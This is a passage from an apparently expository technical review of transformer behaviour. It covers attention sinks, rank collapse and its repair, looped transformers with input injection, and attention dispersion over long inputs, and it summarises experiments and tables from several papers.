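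Barbero and colleagues then trained similar models on 30 billion tokens, varying how they treated the first token. Training texts often contain several documents in a row, and in some runs tokens could attend only within their own document.

| Training | Test input | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special first token, attention across documents | Text alone | 65% | 2.70 |
| Special token always first, attention across documents | Token and text | 91% | 2.69 |
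| Special token always first, attention across documents | Text alone | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| No special first token, attention within documents | Text alone | 28% | 2.67 |
| Special token always first, attention within documents | Token and text | 91% | 2.67 |

A sink formed even without a special token, so being in the first position is enough to produce one. A model trained with the special token always in front depended on it. When the token was removed, the sinks vanished and the loss nearly tripled. This does not show that the token representations collapsed, because the test again removed something that had been present throughout training.

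The model in the fourth row had sinks in only 28% of its heads, but it predicted text as well as the one with sinks in 91%. This is some evidence against Barbero and colleagues' claim that sinks may be necessary. Their account might still explain the result, since tokens that attend only within one document have fewer other tokens to mix with, which makes a sink less necessary.

Larger Llama 3.1 models have more attention sinks. Over 170 prompts, the share of heads giving the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues' introduction describes the 405-billion result as a share of attention, but it is a share of heads. The larger models have wider activations and more heads as well as more layers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth.

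In the GPT-2 experiments, tokens outside any cluster made up only about half of the tokens after layer 7 of trained GPT-2 Large, but they received almost 90% of the attention. A sink may explain this too. The experimenters suggest that one isolated token in a fixed position could account for it.

### How collapse arises during training

The risk of collapse during training depends on where the network normalises its activations. The original Transformer uses Post-Norm, which adds the output of attention or the feed-forward layer to the skip connection and then normalises the sum. Most large models now use Pre-Norm, which normalises only the input to attention and the feed-forward layer and leaves the skip connection unnormalised.

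Wang and colleagues studied left-to-right Post-Norm networks, starting from their random initial weights. Their similarity score t is the squared length of the average activation divided by the average squared length of the activations. At the start of training, a token gives roughly equal weight to itself and every earlier token. The 1,000th and 1,001st tokens therefore average almost the same set of vectors, and attention adds nearly the same vector to both. For long inputs, Wang and colleagues' formula for the increase in t from one attention layer is close to

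s·t(1 − t) / (1 + s·t),

where s reflects the size of the attention output relative to the incoming activation. With standard initial weights, s is 1/9 in every layer of a Post-Norm network, so a similarity of 0.5 rises by about 0.026 in one step. In a Pre-Norm network the activations grow as each layer adds to them. The value of s then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the layer number, and similarity rises more slowly.

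Wang and colleagues checked this in a 48-layer model with about 180 million parameters. The measured increases had the predicted sign and roughly the predicted size. When they subtracted the uniform average from the attention weights, most of the growth in similarity disappeared, which is good evidence that the averaging causes the growth.

High similarity at the start is a problem if training cannot reverse it. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and computes the gradients backwards from the last layer. In a Post-Norm network, each normalisation divides the gradient by the size of the activation it normalised. These activations grow during collapse, so the gradient shrinks at every step backwards unless attention and the feed-forward layers amplify it enough to compensate. A 48-layer network has 96 such steps, so even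 a factor of 0.8 at each one would shrink the gradient by a factor of about two billion. In a Pre-Norm network, the gradient can avoid these divisions by flowing back along the skip connection.

The collapse can be sudden. Wang and colleagues' network trained stably for 40,000 steps at a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.0006, but at 0.0008 it collapsed around step 2,644. Within about ten steps, the gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, while those in the late layers changed much less. Both runs used the same architecture and initialisation scheme, so the growth in similarity at initialisation cannot explain why only one collapsed. Wang and colleagues do not explain what triggered the collapse.

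### Why a collapsed network predicts only token frequencies

If every token has the same final activation, the model makes the same prediction at every position. The best it can do is give each token a probability equal to its frequency. On a text that alternates between "tick" and "tock", a working model soon predicts each word with almost no loss, while a collapsed model can do no better than give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 per word.

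Wang and colleagues proved that the limit is almost as strict for a network close to collapse. If the final activations of n tokens lie within a total distance ε of their average, the loss can be at most 2‖W‖ε/√n below the frequency loss, where ‖W‖ is the size of the unembedding matrix. In their collapsed runs, the loss stayed near the frequency loss. It was closer to the loss for token frequencies over many texts than to the loss for frequencies within each text, which suggests that the networks had lost most of the differences between texts as well as those between tokens.

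Once the predictions match the token frequencies, the gradients of all the weights in the collapsed layers are zero, so training has almost no signal to use. If all tokens have the same value vector, the gradients of the query and key weights are zero because every weighted average of the values is the same, so changing the attention weights doesn't change the output. Hofmann and Mäder credit this result to Noci and colleagues (2022), who derived it for networks at initialisation.

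### Attempts to repair a collapsed network

Hofmann and Mäder asked whether an extra term in the loss could restore a collapsed network. They used Pre-Norm models with 9 to 11 million parameters and caused the collapse by lowering α to 0.02. They measured it with the "stable rank", which they computed by subtracting the average activation and dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest of these squares. A stable rank of 1 means that the remaining differences between tokens all lie along one line, so the tokens can still differ. The loss is stronger evidence of damage. It was between 7.55 and 7.63, at least 1.7 above that of a healthy network and almost the same as the 7.64 of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

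Hofmann and Mäder first simply trained the 18 collapsed networks for another 4,000 steps, and none recovered. They then tried several loss terms that reward differences between tokens, including a penalty whose gradient fades as the stable rank approaches 1 and a "hinge" whose gradient stays the same size however complete the collapse. The hinge's gradient was about 9% as large as that of the ordinary loss, and 31% in a stronger version, but no network recovered with any of the terms. Strengthening the added gradient up to tenfold and exempting it from the usual cap on gradient size did not help either.

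In 12-layer networks, the hinge's gradient was 0.34 in the first layer but only 0.0006 in the last, although the late layers complete the collapse. The hinge spread out the tokens in the first layer, but they merged again in later layers. The ordinary loss gave the query and key weights a gradient below 0.000001 in every layer of 17 of the 18 networks, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 per layer in healthy networks.

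Restoring the skip connection worked much better than the loss terms. When Hofmann and Mäder gradually raised α back to 1, all 18 networks regained their rank. When they raised it to 1 in one step, the query and key gradients grew about ten-million-fold before any weight had changed. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the loss terms were tested with α held at 0.02, which left the cause of the collapse in place, whereas raising α removed it.

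The collapse was also harder to reverse than to cause. Every network had been healthy at α = 0.1 as α was lowered, but resetting a collapsed network to 0.1 restored the rank in only 7 of 18 cases. Resetting to 0.3 worked in seven of the eight networks in the first group. Delay made recovery harder, and no 24-layer network recovered at 0.3 after 500 or more further steps in the collapsed state. Even the networks that regained their rank ended with losses 0.21 to 0.56 above those of healthy ones, perhaps partly because they had lost training time.

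A milder collapse occurred when Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps in eight healthy networks with intact skip connections. The rank collapsed within ten steps, but the query and key weights still received usable gradients, and all eight networks regained their rank without treatment. With a multiplier of 32, none recovered within the 4,000 steps allowed, although their rank was rising. So we can't tell from low rank alone whether a network is stuck. The size of the query and key gradients helps explain the difference between the two kinds of collapse, but it predicted recovery no better than the loss did.

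Collapse seems easier to prevent than to repair. In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer Post-Norm network at a high learning rate and saw the variance of its activations grow as the tokens aligned, after which training failed. When they multiplied the outputs of attention and the feed-forward layers by 1/24, both trends reversed before training broke down. Because the variance could grow again later in training, they also added a loss term that penalises variance above 1. This term acts while gradients still reach the weights, which may be why it helps where Hofmann and Mäder's terms failed.

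With a further change to the normalisation, the full method reached a perplexity of 19.1 on held-out text. A standard Pre-Norm network reached 20.2 and a plain Post-Norm network 24.8, each at its best learning rate. Post-Norm networks can therefore train well if something controls their activations.

### Spreading out activations to improve arithmetic

A network can train normally and still use few directions in its middle layers. Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Seq-VCR*, found this in GPT-2 Small when multiplying two five-digit numbers. They measured the entropy of the squared singular values, which is closely related to effective rank, and found a clear dip in the middle layers both before and after ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that the dip prevents the model from storing carried digits and other intermediate results.

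Their remedy, Seq-VCR, adds a term to the loss. At each position i in the text, it takes the covariance matrix Cᵢ of the activations across the different inputs in a training batch. For T positions and d dimensions, the term is

(1/Td) Σᵢ Σₖ [λ₁ max(0, 1 − √(Cᵢ,ₖₖ + η)) + λ₂ Σₘ≠ₖ (Cᵢ,ₖₘ)²].

The first part penalises any dimension whose standard deviation is below about 1. The second penalises dimensions that vary together. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each part, and η is a small number for numerical stability. Arefin and colleagues apply the term to a learned 2,048-dimensional projection of GPT-2's activations.

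The term compares different inputs at the same position, whereas rank collapse concerns different tokens in the same input. The term could therefore be zero despite complete rank collapse, if all the tokens within each input were identical but the inputs differed enough from one another. But the entropy across tokens rose when Arefin and colleagues used the term.

Pause tokens are dummy tokens placed between the question and the answer to give the model extra positions to compute in. A small model with Seq-VCR and two pause tokens got 99.5% of five-digit multiplications exactly right. Models of the same size without this combination scored 0%, and GPT-4 scored 44% when it saw five worked examples and wrote out its steps. GPT-4 had no special training for the task, so the comparison with the other small models is more informative.

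Pause tokens alone did not remove the dip in entropy, so the extra positions cannot explain the greater spread of the activations. However, the 99.5% result came from the combination, and the higher entropy may not be what made the arithmetic work. Adding more pause tokens did not consistently help, even on the harder problems. The model with two pause tokens answered about five times faster than one that wrote out its intermediate steps, with similar accuracy.

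## Running the layers more times than in training

ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, has weights for only one layer and applies them 12 or 24 times, depending on the version. The layer's input and output both have one vector per token, of the same width, so the layer can be applied again to its own output. The model can therefore be run past its trained depth without adding weights, by raising the setting for the number of layers. This allows a direct test of whether weights that keep token vectors distinct at the trained depth still do so beyond it.

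### ALBERT past its trained depth

The experiments on GPT-2 and BERT also included two sizes of ALBERT, run on the same prompts for up to 48 layers. ALBERT Base has 768 dimensions and was trained at a depth of 12 layers, while ALBERT XLarge has 2,048 dimensions and was trained at a depth of 24.

In Base, the effective rank rose sharply at first, stayed nearly level until about layer 12 and then fell steeply. In a 24-layer run, every pair of tokens had a cosine similarity close to 1 by about layer 20, and no later layer separated them. XLarge reportedly followed a similar course.

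With random weights, Base collapsed much sooner. Its interaction energy, which rises as tokens move closer together, climbed from the start and levelled off at about layer 5, and its effective rank eventually fell below 2. In the trained models, the energy was lowest near the trained depth, so by this measure the tokens were most spread out near the layer whose output the training loss used.

Attention also broadened once trained ALBERT ran past its trained depth. The network of attention links was easy to cut in two up to that depth and became harder to cut only afterward, which means that tokens had begun to attend outside their own groups. Broader attention mixes tokens faster, but it could also result from the merging, since tokens with similar activations get similar attention scores.

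Geshkovski and colleagues had already plotted the cosine similarities between token vectors in ALBERT XLarge for one paragraph from Wikipedia. The share of pairs near 1 grew all the way to layer 24, the end of the trained depth, and grew further when they continued to layer 48. So some tokens merge within the trained depth, and extra layers intensify the merging. The effective rank can still stay level over those trained layers, because a few tight groups can form while the full set of vectors remains spread over many directions.

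The experimenters report that the collapsed model outputs one or two tokens over and over. This looks like the loops in generated text, but here the repetition arises within a single forward pass. They did not report prediction accuracy at each depth, so it is unclear whether ALBERT's output fails when the rank starts to fall or earlier. It could well fail earlier, because the activations after layer 12 are ready for the output step, and the block was never trained to take them as input.

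### Why one block leads to one point

An attractor is a state that an update moves other states towards. For example, the update h → 0.5h + 1 moves every number towards 2. A block that runs repeatedly with the same weights has the same attractor each time, so every pass moves the activation towards the same state. In a network with separate weights, one layer may move the activation towards 2 and the next towards −2, as h → 0.5h − 1 does. If these two updates alternate, the activation ends up switching between about 0.67 and −0.67 instead of settling at either attractor. The experimenters attribute the complete collapse of randomly weighted ALBERT, but not of randomly weighted GPT-2, to this difference.

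That explanation seems incomplete. Two tokens that start at 0 and 8 under the alternating updates are 4 apart after one layer and 2 apart after two, just as they would be with a single repeated update. Alternating the updates keeps the tokens from settling at fixed values, but they still merge. The difference in normalization between the two models could matter as much. ALBERT uses Post-Norm and GPT-2 uses Pre-Norm, and tokens in randomly weighted networks become similar more slowly with Pre-Norm. A cleaner test would give all layers of a randomly weighted GPT-2 the same weights and change nothing else.

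### Convergence that keeps the input

Convergence is harmful when different inputs converge to the same point. Suppose a single number h starts at the input x and is updated by h → 0.5h. Inputs of 1 and 3 are about 0.002 apart after ten steps, and both converge to 0. If the update is instead h → 0.5h + x, which adds the input again at every step, an input of 1 converges to 2 and an input of 3 converges to 6, whatever the starting value of h. Both updates halve the distance to their fixed point at every step, but the second preserves the input because its fixed point, 2x, depends on x.

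Looped Transformers can do the same through *input injection*. In a typical design, a few ordinary layers called the "prelude" turn the tokens into vectors. The repeated block receives these vectors at every loop, together with its own previous output. A few more layers, called the "coda", turn the final state into a prediction. Each token has its own injected vector, so injection can keep apart both different inputs and the tokens within one input. ALBERT has no injection, so its input enters only at the start.

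In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) proved that for almost any setting of the weights, a loop without injection has only isolated fixed points. A continuous range of fixed points requires the weights to have exactly the right values. For example, every value is a fixed point of the update h → h, so it preserves any input, but the only fixed point of h → 0.999h is 0. If a model without injection converges, the input can therefore only determine which of the isolated points it reaches. With injection, a small change in the input can shift the fixed point itself.

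Isolated fixed points might be enough for a puzzle with a limited number of answers, but Labovich's second argument is that training can hardly teach the model to choose between them. Near an attracting fixed point, the influence of the starting state shrinks exponentially with the number of loops. After T steps of h → 0.5h, raising the input by 1 changes the result by only 0.5^T, so the training signal about the input fades. For h → 0.5h + x, which adds the input x at every step, the same change shifts the result by an amount that approaches 2.

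Labovich trained single-layer looped Transformers on sudoku, chess and running totals of bit strings, and ranked them by their accuracy on harder problems after 500 loops. For every task and type of normalisation, the best model with injection beat the best one without it. On running totals, models without injection scored 0% in every configuration. But the test for that task used longer strings as well as more loops than training, with 512 bits instead of 32.

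Ordinary language models run in a loop can also reach the same state from different starting points. *Defying Transformers*, an informal blog post, describes experiments on 20 models from the OLMo 2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. Each run began with one random vector in place of a token. After each pass, the next input was the average of all the token embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by the model's output probabilities. Each model had ten random starts. In 16 of the 20 models, the runs that converged reached only one or two distinct points, usually within a few dozen passes. In the other four, no run converged.

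OLMo 2 7B Instruct reached a point that was 97% the embedding of the character "<". With only one input token, attention has nothing to average, so this cannot be rank collapse. The rest of the model, together with the conversion from probabilities back to a vector, was enough to erase the starting point. The counts exclude runs that failed to converge, so they do not show how often the starting point is erased.

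### Which looped language models settle

Several groups have trained language models that loop a block of layers. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four such models for 128 loops on 256 school-level mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. Three of the models use input injection: Huginn-0125, Parcae with 770 million parameters, and a "retrofitted" Llama, converted to looping after ordinary training. The fourth, Ouro with 1.4 billion parameters, has no injection.

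Blayney and colleagues measured how far each layer's activations were from their values at loop 128. This distance is zero at loop 128 by definition, so what matters is how soon it becomes small. It became small quickly in the three models with injection, but Ouro's activations kept drifting.

A model that has settled still changes its activations within each loop. Suppose the block has two layers, one that halves h and one that adds x, so a full loop is h → 0.5h + x. With x = 1, the activation settles at 1 after the first layer and 2 after the second, and it alternates between these values for as long as the model runs. Blayney and colleagues found cycles of this kind in the three models that settled. Each layer's attention pattern also became nearly the same from one loop to the next.

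The state that Huginn settles into keeps useful information. Blayney and colleagues trained simple classifiers to answer multiple-choice science questions from Huginn's activations. Accuracy rose considerably over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off. If the activations had merged, the classifiers would have had no information to use.

Ouro normally runs for four loops. Blayney and colleagues cite earlier tests in which more loops lowered its scores, while Huginn's scores stayed level or improved beyond its training range. They also found that Ouro's attention patterns moved increasingly far from those in its trained range. The failure is therefore a drift away from the states shaped by training. Their results don't show whether this drift involves collapse, because they did not measure how similar Ouro's tokens became to one another. Ouro also lacks a coda, so the last layers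 of each loop prepare a prediction and the first layers of the next loop partly undo that preparation.

Ouro and Huginn differ in much more than injection, so Blayney and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. Leaving aside the attention and feed-forward terms, one loop of a model such as Parcae is

h → Ah + Be,

where e is the injected vector and A and B are matrices. Whether repeated multiplication by A makes vectors shrink depends on its spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Below 1, the old state fades and the injected input determines where h ends up. At exactly 1, the old state need not fade. The update h → h + x, for example, takes an input of 1 through 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

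They replaced A with a single number ρ in models of 140 million parameters and trained them with a random number of loops, eight on average and at most 16. With ρ = 0.25, activation size and perplexity stayed steady up to 128 loops. With ρ = 1, the activations kept growing, and perplexity rose outside the trained range of loops. This failure is divergence, as in the example h → h + x, where inputs of 1 and 3 move further apart with each loop and the later layers receive larger numbers than any they received in training.

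Standard training seems to keep ρ below 1. Blayney and colleagues measured values of 0.45 to 0.52 in three retrofitted models. At 0.48, the value for retrofitted Llama, ten loops would reduce the linear contribution of the starting state to roughly 0.06% of its original size. The starting weights help, since a common initialisation scheme starts a wide model with a ρ of about 0.82. Without injection, the skip connection makes A the identity matrix, so ρ is exactly 1. This analysis does not strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the state that passes from layer to layer.

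In 12-layer models with random weights, every version without injection was unstable. In one of them, the activations grew without limit, so each loop's contribution became relatively small and hardly changed their direction. The cosine similarity between first-layer activations at different loops was therefore high, which made the model look as if it had converged.

ALBERT and Ouro both lack injection, but ALBERT's tokens merge while Ouro's activations drift. These results are compatible because merging means that different tokens become alike at the same loop, while drift means that a token's activations keep changing from one loop to the next. Drift can therefore occur whether or not tokens merge. Removing injection takes away one safeguard, but it doesn't determine which failure follows.

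### Running past a correct answer

Extra loops can improve a model's accuracy up to a point and then reduce it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a small looped model to decide which points of a network are connected, using three loops and chains of four points. When tested on chains of 16 points, the model identified every connection correctly with six loops, but it missed some with fewer loops and reported false ones with more.

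Their model is simple enough for an exact description. It uses attention without the softmax and has no skip connections, feed-forward layers or input injection. Each token stands for one point of the network, and the activations after t loops form the matrix

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E).

P describes the direct links, and each further power of P spreads information one more step. Each loop triples the number of steps, so three loops give 27 and six give 729. E is a uniform matrix with identical rows. If γ, which comes from the learned weights, is 1, the model only spreads information along the network. If γ is below 1, each loop also pulls all tokens towards the same vector.

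Training produces a γ below 1 whenever information hasn't finished spreading at the trained depth. The term in brackets then contains an error as well as the correct answer, so making the term slightly smaller lowers the training loss. If γ is 0.998, the factor in front of the brackets is still 0.97 after three loops, but falls to 0.48 after six and 0.11 after seven.

For two separate chains of equal length, this eventually makes unconnected points look connected. The model scores each pair of points between 0 and 1, and with this γ an unconnected pair scores about 0.35 after six loops and 0.80 after seven. If the threshold for a connection is 0.5, the seventh loop turns a correct answer into a wrong one because the model's tokens collapse.

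When Yang and colleagues used more training loops, less error remained at the trained depth, so γ moved closer to 1 and the range of successful loop counts widened. This might also explain ALBERT's behavior, since a pull that has almost no effect over 12 layers could dominate after 20. But ALBERT has a softmax, skip connections and feed-forward layers, and nobody has isolated such a pull in its weights.

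Overshooting also occurs in models with input injection. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, looped a three-layer block on four tasks: adding binary numbers, copying a sequence, listing its distinct symbols, and a task on nested brackets. Training inputs were shorter than 20 symbols or digits, and test inputs were 20 to 60 long. For a test input of length n, Kuo and colleagues checked the output after every loop from 1 to n + 2. They compared the share of inputs with at least one correct output to the accuracy at the loop count that the method prescribes.

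Some of Kuo and colleagues' models used as many loops as the input had symbols, in both training and testing. On the bracket task, these models produced the correct answer at some loop count for 66.6% of the inputs, but at the prescribed count for only 34.2%. Almost all the other counts they checked were lower than the prescribed one, so for most of the inputs answered correctly only at another count, the model must have reached the correct answer and then moved away from it. Kuo and colleagues did not measure the token cloud, so there is no evidence that collapse caused the change.

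### Training at more than one loop count

If a model's answer is always read after the same number of loops in training, the model isn't trained to keep that answer in later loops. Kuo and colleagues therefore varied the number of loops. In one version, they drew it at random from within five loops of the input length. In another, called RL-Halting, a small added component learned a probability for each loop count and received a higher reward when stopping there gave a lower loss. They trained 32 copies of each model on addition and 18 on each of the other tasks, with at most 20 loops.

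| Task | Loops in training | Correct at some loop count | Correct at the prescribed count | Spread between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 |
| Addition | Input length | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 |
| Addition | Input length ± 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 |
| Addition | Learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 |
| Copying | 20 | 62.3% | 33.0% | 27.7 |
| Copying | Input length | 68.7% | 43.8% | 13.2 |
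| Copying | Input length ± 5 | 55.9% | 54.4% | 8.5 |
| Copying | Learned | 43.2% | 41.3% | 2.7 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the first accuracy column across training runs. With random loop counts, the two accuracy columns were nearly equal, so these models seldom lost a correct answer once they had it. Learned stopping gave the best accuracy on addition, the bracket task (93.2% at the prescribed count) and distinct symbols (77.5%). On copying, its results were very consistent from run to run but less accurate than those from random counts.

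The randomness is not essential, because the spread between runs also fell when Kuo and colleagues averaged the loss over several loop counts in each training step. Their tests with more loops also used longer inputs, so even the best scores combine the effects of length and depth.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, tested extra loops without changing the task. They trained Huginn-style language models with injection, always using five loops. Running one of these models for 64 loops raised its perplexity by more than 25%, so injection alone had not made it settle at a useful fixed point. The rise in perplexity does not show whether the tokens merged or the state only moved past the one the coda could use.

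Huang and colleagues almost removed the problem by changing how they computed the gradient. Normally, training traces each weight's effect back through all five loops, which allows the whole path to be tuned so that the state is right at exactly the fifth loop. They instead traced it through only the last two loops and treated the state entering those loops as fixed. The resulting model's perplexity rose by at most 2% at 64 loops.

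Near a fixed point, this shortcut leaves out little of the gradient. If each loop applies h → 0.5h + x, raising x by 1 eventually raises h by 2. The last loop contributes 1 of that 2, the one before it 0.5, the one before that 0.25, and so on, so the last two loops account for 75% and the last four for 94%. The gradient has to include fewer loops when the update contracts faster.

Huang and colleagues also compared training with a fixed count of five loops to training with random counts averaging five. The fixed count gave the lowest perplexity at five loops but much worse results at other depths. Random counts gave steady results across depths, with slightly higher perplexity at five. A third version learned the distribution of counts during training, and its results fell between the two. It could draw up to 64 loops, so its stability at such depths comes at least partly from having trained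 at them. This makes it weaker evidence of stability beyond the trained depth than Blayney and colleagues' models, which trained with at most 16 loops and stayed stable to 128.

A second test checked whether the stored keys and values had nearly stopped changing between loops. For each earlier token, Huang and colleagues kept only the keys and values from the last loop, and used them at every loop when processing later tokens. This saves memory, and it should do little harm if the keys and values barely change. In models with 1.6 billion parameters, it cut the fixed-count version's GSM8K accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2%. With the same change, the random-count version scored 47.6% and the learned version 47.9%.

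Normalisation can help a looped model settle, but its effect depends on where it is applied. Labovich found that normalising the output of each loop made stable fixed points easier to reach. In sudoku models normalised this way, the full loop had a spectral radius below 1 at every converged state, and the radius was substantially higher when calculated without the normalisation. The best normalised model beat the best unnormalised one by 13 points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. However, in Blayney and colleagues' random networks, Ouro's arrangement of normalisation was unstable even with injection. They also argue that repeatedly normalising the state in Huginn suppresses useful variation in how its layers mix tokens.

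Where the input enters the loop also affects how quickly errors shrink. Suppose combining the state with the input multiplies the state by 0.5, and the layer then adds *a* times the result. If the skip connection carries the combined value, each loop multiplies an error in the state by 0.5(1 + *a*). For *a* between −0.1 and 0.1, this factor is 0.45 to 0.55, so errors shrink quickly. If the skip connection carries the old state and the input affects only the layer's update, the factor is 1 + 0.5*a*, or 0.95 to 1.05, so errors shrink slowly or grow. In Labovich's sudoku tests, Pre-Norm models whose skip connection carried the old state never converged to a fixed point, while those that carried the combined value sometimes did. With normalisation after each loop, the two designs performed about equally well.

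Parcae makes the carried-over state contract by multiplying each of its entries by a learned factor between 0 and 1 before adding the input. Huang and colleagues also removed the part of the carried-over state that points in the same direction as the injected vector, because that part can amplify or cancel the input. In tests at five loops, this lowered perplexity by 0.3% to 1.4% compared with Parcae's method. Neither method guarantees that the full loop will settle, because the attention and feed-forward layers that follow the carryover can still enlarge differences.

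## How attention spreads out over long inputs

A longer input changes every attention step, because the softmax divides a total weight of 1 among more tokens. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 higher than the others, which all have equal scores. Its weight among n tokens is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), where e⁵ is about 148.

| Tokens | Weight of the relevant token | Score gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
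| 16 | 0.91 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 13.7 |

The relevant token gets 148 times as much weight as any other token in every row. But among 100,000 tokens, the others together receive more than 99.8% of the weight, so the attention output is almost entirely an average of irrelevant value vectors. Keeping the relevant token's weight at 0.9 requires a score gap of ln(9(n − 1)) for n tokens, which grows by about 2.3 each time the text becomes ten times longer. Researchers call this spreading of attention towards equal weights *attention dispersion*.

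### Why every weight shrinks

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention must disperse if its scores stay within fixed limits. Let every score lie between m and M, however long the text is. The exponential of any one score is at most e^M, and the softmax divides it by a sum of n terms that are each at least e^m. No weight can therefore exceed e^M/(n·e^m). Swapping m and M gives the smallest possible weight, so with δ = M − m,

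e^(−δ)/n ≤ weight ≤ e^δ/n.

Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n, so every token's weight does too, including that of the most relevant token.

The scores in a trained Transformer have such limits. The vocabulary is finite, so the starting vectors have a maximum length. An average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, and a feed-forward layer with fixed weights turns vectors of limited length into vectors of limited length. The queries, the keys and their dot products therefore stay bounded at every layer. Veličković and colleagues conclude that every head that attends to the whole text must eventually disperse. This conclusion does not apply to heads that attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens.

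How soon a head disperses depends heavily on δ, the spread of its scores, because δ appears in an exponent. Veličković and colleagues ran two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average spread of 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. With a spread of 5.7, no token among 4,000 can get more than 7% of the weight, even if it has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest. But the largest spread in Gemma 7B was 32.7, and a head with that spread could give one token 90% of its weight among more than ten trillion tokens. The theorem still applies to that head, but it only forces the head to disperse at lengths far beyond practical use.

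### A model trained on at most 16 items

Veličković and colleagues demonstrated dispersion in a small model with a single attention head. Each item in a set had a random number between 0 and 1 and one of ten labels, and the model had to output the label of the item with the largest number. The model was trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. With 16 items, the head attended sharply to the correct one, but its attention spread more evenly as the sets grew. Accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

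This decline probably has another cause besides dispersion. The items' values all lie between 0 and 1, so they get closer together as the number of items grows. The average gap between the two largest values is about 0.06 with 16 items and 0.00006 with 16,384. The relevant item's lead in score therefore shrinks, whereas in the example above it stayed at 5. The model may sometimes give the highest score to the wrong item, which sharper attention would not correct.

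Sharpening attention improved accuracy slightly. The softmax can divide all scores by a temperature θ, which equals 1/β, where β is the inverse temperature in the particle model. A lower θ makes attention more selective. In the "adaptive temperature" method of Veličković and colleagues, the model computes the entropy of each set of attention weights and lowers θ when the weights are too even. Without retraining, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. A temperature of zero would put all the weight on the highest-scoring item, so the correct item would get none whenever another item scored higher.

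The same adjustment did not work in Gemma 2B without retraining. Veličković and colleagues tested it on algorithmic tasks in which a number often spans several tokens, so a head that puts all its weight on one token misses part of the number. When they applied adaptive temperature during fine-tuning, the model outperformed one fine-tuned without it on nearly all of the 30 tasks.

### How attention outputs become alike

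Dispersion also makes attention outputs more similar from one input to the next. If each token has a value of 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a head attends equally to n independent tokens, the standard deviation of its output across inputs is 1/√n. That is 0.25 for 16 tokens and 0.008 for 16,384, so almost all long inputs give an output close to zero.

In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) proved a general version of this for a fixed query, independent tokens from a finite vocabulary and value vectors that average to zero. Unequal attention weights do not prevent it, because no weight can exceed e^δ/n and the output still averages over many tokens. In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025) showed that attention over n random tokens approaches its infinite-token limit with an error of at most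 a constant times 1/√n. Convergence can be far slower when attention is close to picking only the highest-scoring token, a case for which they established only a logarithmic rate.

Vanishing variance means that different inputs give similar attention outputs, whereas rank collapse means that the tokens within one input become similar. Dispersion can also cause rank collapse, but only under restrictive conditions. If every token attends to all the others and there are no skip connections, one completely dispersed layer gives all tokens the same activation, so every later layer has equal scores and disperses too. Veličković and colleagues point out that this does not follow in models with skip connections or a causal mask. Skip connections also carry the last token's own activation past each attention layer, so vanishing variance alone does not establish last-token collapse.

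Li and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens of real text are not independent, so they also measured the effect in Llama-3.2-1B. At each length they ran 100 inputs and recorded one component of the first layer's attention output. With random tokens and no positional encoding, that component's standard deviation across inputs fell roughly as 1/√n. With positional encoding it still fell clearly, for both random tokens and ordinary sentences. The effect therefore occurs even when the proof's assumptions don't hold, at least in the first layer. Later layers receive activations that already combine information from many tokens, so their outputs might behave differently.

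A smaller attention output can cause errors even when it still contains the relevant information. Suppose a feed-forward unit computes max(0, h − 0.5), and in training h is either 1 or −1. The unit outputs 0.5 or 0, so it distinguishes the two cases. If a longer input shrinks h to 0.25 or −0.25, the two values still differ, but the unit outputs 0 for both because its threshold suits only the scale of h in training.

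Li and colleagues found this kind of shift in one-layer models trained on inputs of up to 16 tokens. On longer inputs, the components of the attention output became less spread out and their mean drifted, so the feed-forward layer received values unlike those it had trained on. They then trained models that normalise the attention output before passing it on. For example, normalisation would turn an output of (0.25, −0.25) back into (1, −1). They tested these models on finding the largest item and on "dictionary lookup", which means finding the item that matches a query. The table gives average accuracy over 100 training runs.

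| Task | Method | 16 tokens | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest item | Baseline | 99.6% | 78.0% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| Largest item | Normalisation | 99.6% | 81.0% | 49.2% | 22.6% |
| Largest item | Adaptive temperature | 99.6% | 81.2% | 54.2% | 27.1% |
| Largest item | Both | 99.7% | 84.0% | 58.9% | 30.4% |
| Lookup | Baseline | 99.3% | 67.6% | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Lookup | Normalisation | 99.4% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 22.4% |
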